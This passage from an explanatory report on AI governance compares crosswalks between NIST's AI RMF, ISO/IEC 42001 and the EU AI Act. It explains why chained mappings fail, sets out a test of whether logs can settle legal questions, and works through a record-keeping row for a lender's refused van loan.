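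Finally, a row can go out of date when either of the documents it compares changes. Chaturvedi and colleagues state that the AI Act's main high-risk duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but the EU had by then postponed them to December 2027. The crosswalk that Leung and colleagues published in June 2026 includes the 2011 US guidance on model risk, which bank supervisors had replaced in April with a version that leaves out generative AI. NIST based its crosswalk on the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, before the standard came out. Every row should give the version of both documents and the date someone last compared them.

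### Why mappings cannot be chained

If one crosswalk links NIST's framework to an ISO standard and another links the standard to a law, a lender may want to skip the middle document. This can fail even if both crosswalks are accurate. Suppose three documents contain these requirements:

- a voluntary framework: {1: keep an inventory, 2: monitor the system}
- a standard: {2: monitor the system, 3: log events}
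- a law: {3: log events, 4: keep the logs for six months}

The framework and the law each overlap with the standard but not with each other, so following the entire framework would not fulfill any of a lender's duties under the law.

More generally, if the middle document has n requirements, and the first document shares a of them and the last shares b, then the first and last share at least a + b − n. Here that minimum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If the middle document had ten requirements and shared eight with each of the others, the minimum would be six. But a plain crosswalk doesn't record a or b, so readers can't calculate this minimum from it.

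A chain of mappings is reliable if each document contains everything in the next, because the first then contains everything in the last. A chain in which each document only "supports" the next is not necessarily reliable. For example, an inventory may support one part of a monitoring plan while a different part of the plan supports logging, so the inventory itself may not help with logging.

A chain of mappings can link requirements that have little to do with each other. In NIST's crosswalk, clause B.6.2.6 appears beside fifteen subcategories. A reader could start from Govern 1.7, on retiring systems, and go through that clause to Measure 2.4, then to the ISO clause on event logs, and then to Article 12. The lender's procedure for switching off old models would then appear to be connected with its legal duty to log live ones.

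A tool in NIST's online catalogue links two documents through a third in this way. Keller and colleagues say the results are neither verified nor authoritative and are meant as a starting point for the user's own analysis. They add that even an "equal" relationship would not mean that implementing one item amounts to complying with the other.

### When a record can answer a legal question

A lender could avoid all these mistakes and still have a record that isn't enough to settle the question in dispute. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) proposes a test of whether a record is enough, called evidentiary adequacy. It applies to yes-or-no findings about particular events, such as whether a person could have stopped the lender from refusing the courier. If D is the true answer and E is the record, the record is enough to answer the question only if some procedure f gives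 f(E) = D in every case the question covers.

Suppose the log shows that an officer confirmed the refusal at 15:42. The officer may have had ten minutes to read the file and the power to overrule the model, or the screen may have had only a "confirm" button. If both situations would leave the same log entry, the mapping f would give the same answer for both and be wrong in one of them. Hashing and time-stamping the entry would not help.

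Janssen considers questions of the form "Did event X, of legal category C, stand in relation R to event Y?" and works through four questions to argue that a record can be used to answer one of this form only if it contains both the legal category and the relation, explicitly or in some equivalent form.

| Question | What a bare log shows | What the record must add |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the controlled environment? | The software sent something | What kind of data it was, and whether the destination was outside |
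| Could a person intervene? | The system acted | Who had authority to stop it, and how long they had |
| Did an information barrier hold? | One agent read a file and another sent a message | Whether the message drew on the file, and which side of the barrier each was on |
| Was delegated authority valid? | An agent used a permission | When it began, what it covered, and whether anyone had revoked it |

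In the information barrier example, one agent is allowed to read confidential papers about a deal, and another is allowed to message a bank's traders. A breach occurs only if information from the papers reaches the traders, so checking each action separately can't reveal it.

Janssen compares existing frameworks with this test. NIST's AI RMF describes processes and outcomes but does not specify such a record. ISO/IEC 42001, under which auditors can certify a management system, does not define such a record either. Article 12 of the AI Act requires automatic logs but does not, on its face, require them to include the legal categories or relations. Software that traces where data came from supplies relations but not legal categories. Janssen thinks Article 14, on human oversight, gives companies a stronger reason to keep fuller records, because a company can't use a log that omits the officer's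 powers to show that oversight was possible. Janssen does not claim that the Act requires any particular format.

Janssen excludes fairness, non-discrimination and explainability from the test, which depend on patterns or judgement, so the test can't determine whether the lender treats self-employed people unfairly. It also misses information that travels outside the recorded channels, for example when an employee reads something on one screen and types it into another. A false record can also pass. Passing the test is necessary for answering the question but, as Janssen makes clear, not sufficient.

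The criterion may also be true by definition. The "bare log" in Janssen's examples lacks the decisive facts by assumption, so it can't supply them. Many real logs contain more. If a log includes the full text of a bank statement and the address that received it, a lawyer can see that personal data left the company, even if no label marks the transfer. Allowing an "equivalent form" makes the criterion easier to accept, but it then requires little more than that the record contain the facts on which the answer depends. Checking for those facts before a dispute is still useful, because a lender that doubled the size of its logs without recording what officers could do would be no closer to answering the second question in the table.

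Janssen designed an experiment to test whether the criterion matters in practice. Three panels of experts would judge the same cases, with the option to answer "cannot determine". The first panel would get only action logs, the second would also get a record of where information came from, and the third would get both plus the legal categories. If the first panel did as well as the third, Janssen would accept that the criterion was false or trivial in this setting. Nobody had run the experiment when Janssen published the report in July 2026. Even a clear result would not show how many companies keep adequate records.

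### One system of records for several frameworks

Chaturvedi and colleagues are more optimistic about meeting several sets of requirements together. They reviewed 122 studies and 12 regulatory and standards documents, and propose an architecture with layers for the model, the application around it, human review, and governance and redress. They argue that one architecture can satisfy the AI Act, NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and sector guidance because all of them require attention before, during and after deployment. They acknowledge that nobody has measured the cost of doing this and that they have not shown that their architecture works.

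Dhiman proposes a single register of controls and evidence under eight headings, which a company could show to certifiers, business partners and EU authorities. Catapang proposes automatic checks that block an AI system from moving to its next stage if it fails a threshold for performance, legal compliance or environmental impact. Neither claims to settle the legal questions. Dhiman states that, even with the register, certification or use of NIST's framework does not amount to compliance with the AI Act, and Catapang's crosswalk matches controls by purpose, not article by article.

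So these two papers conflict little with Janssen's. A lender can store the courier's prompt once and use it in an internal audit, a certification and a lawsuit, and Janssen's test would apply to the prompt in each. The claim by Chaturvedi and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the test if "satisfy" means that building the layers fulfills every legal duty. It is plausible if "satisfy" means that one set of records can serve several purposes, provided the set meets the strictest applicable rule on content, protection and retention.

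Dhiman's example of a credit-scoring system includes "decision logs" that serve all three frameworks, but does not specify what they contain or how long the bank keeps them. Catapang's checks would produce signed evidence that a version of the loan system had passed its tests, but would not show what that version did with the courier's file. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe a case their architecture could not diagnose, in which every record exists and the person objects to the decision rule itself. A courier who thinks the 640 threshold is unreasonable would be in that position.

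### Laws that make a framework a defence

A legislature can give a voluntary framework legal force. Colorado's original AI Act, passed in 2024, recognised NIST's AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, which the accused company has to prove. The defence also required the company to have found and corrected the violation. Colorado repealed and replaced the act in 2026, as Dhiman notes, so a lender that had built its compliance plan around the original defence would have had to redo the plan.

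Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. The profile suggests more than 200 actions but sets no threshold for compliance, so a court would have to decide how many are enough and which matter most. Because the act refers to the latest version, NIST could also change what the defence requires by revising the profile.

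These laws come closer than any crosswalk to making the framework count as compliance, but a defence against a penalty does not mean the duty was met. The attorney general enforces the act in both states, so the defence applies to a case brought by the state. The lender would still have to give the courier specific reasons under federal credit law.

To use the defence, the lender would need evidence that it followed the profile, such as dated policies and test results. It might also need the courier's prompt. The Texas act prohibits using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, so if someone alleged that the lender had written a discriminatory instruction into the prompt, the prompt would be the best evidence for either side.

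### A mapping row for the van loan

Crosswalks are still useful. Without one, Keller and colleagues write, people copy two documents into a spreadsheet, guess from the headings which parts might match, and reach different answers from others doing the same work elsewhere. NIST's framework has 72 subcategories and ISO/IEC 42001 has 38 controls in its main annex, which makes 2,736 possible pairs. With NIST's crosswalk, a reader interested in monitoring can go straight to three clauses, one of them on event logs. That saves hours, even if the reader then has to open the standard. Scarfone and colleagues add that making a mapping can expose vague wording and duplication in the documents.

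The lender can use a crosswalk to decide what to read, then write its own row for each of its duties. For the courier's refusal, the row might contain the following.

| Part of the row | Entry |
|---|---|
| Framework item | Measure 2.9, on explaining the model and interpreting its output (AI RMF 1.0, January 2023) |
| Legal duty | Regulation B: give specific reasons for a refusal, and keep the application, the information used and the reasons (text checked on 1 September 2025) |
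| Relationship | Supports in part. A general explanation of the model does not supply the courier's reasons |
| Record | The application, bank statements and credit file; the 612, its inputs and the scoring model that produced it; the retrieved pages, prompt, settings and full output; the officer's reason and the letter |
| Holder | The lender holds everything listed above. The provider holds its own server log, and the contract requires it to keep the log and produce it on request |
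| Retention period | At least 12 months from the notice for business credit. The lender keeps the record until 1 October 2030, because applicants have five years to sue, and for longer under a legal hold |
| Test | Twice a year, someone who did not build the system takes a past refusal, recalculates the score and traces every reason in the letter to a fact in the file. The provider has ten working days to produce the matching log |

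The list includes more records than Regulation B clearly requires because the lender may also have to show how it reached its reasons. Someone at the lender should be responsible for updating the row whenever either document changes.

The lender should set an exact pass mark before the first test. In one of Catapang's examples, a chatbot recommends refunds to 65% of one group and 55% of another. The rule flags differences above 0.1, yet Catapang flags this one, which is exactly 0.10. Two auditors could disagree about that result, or about whether a score within a point of 612 counts as a successful recalculation.

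If the lender had run the test in April 2026, it could have found out then that a prompt was missing or a provider was uncooperative. The language model was still available at that time, and the engineer who rewrote the prompt might still have had the old version.
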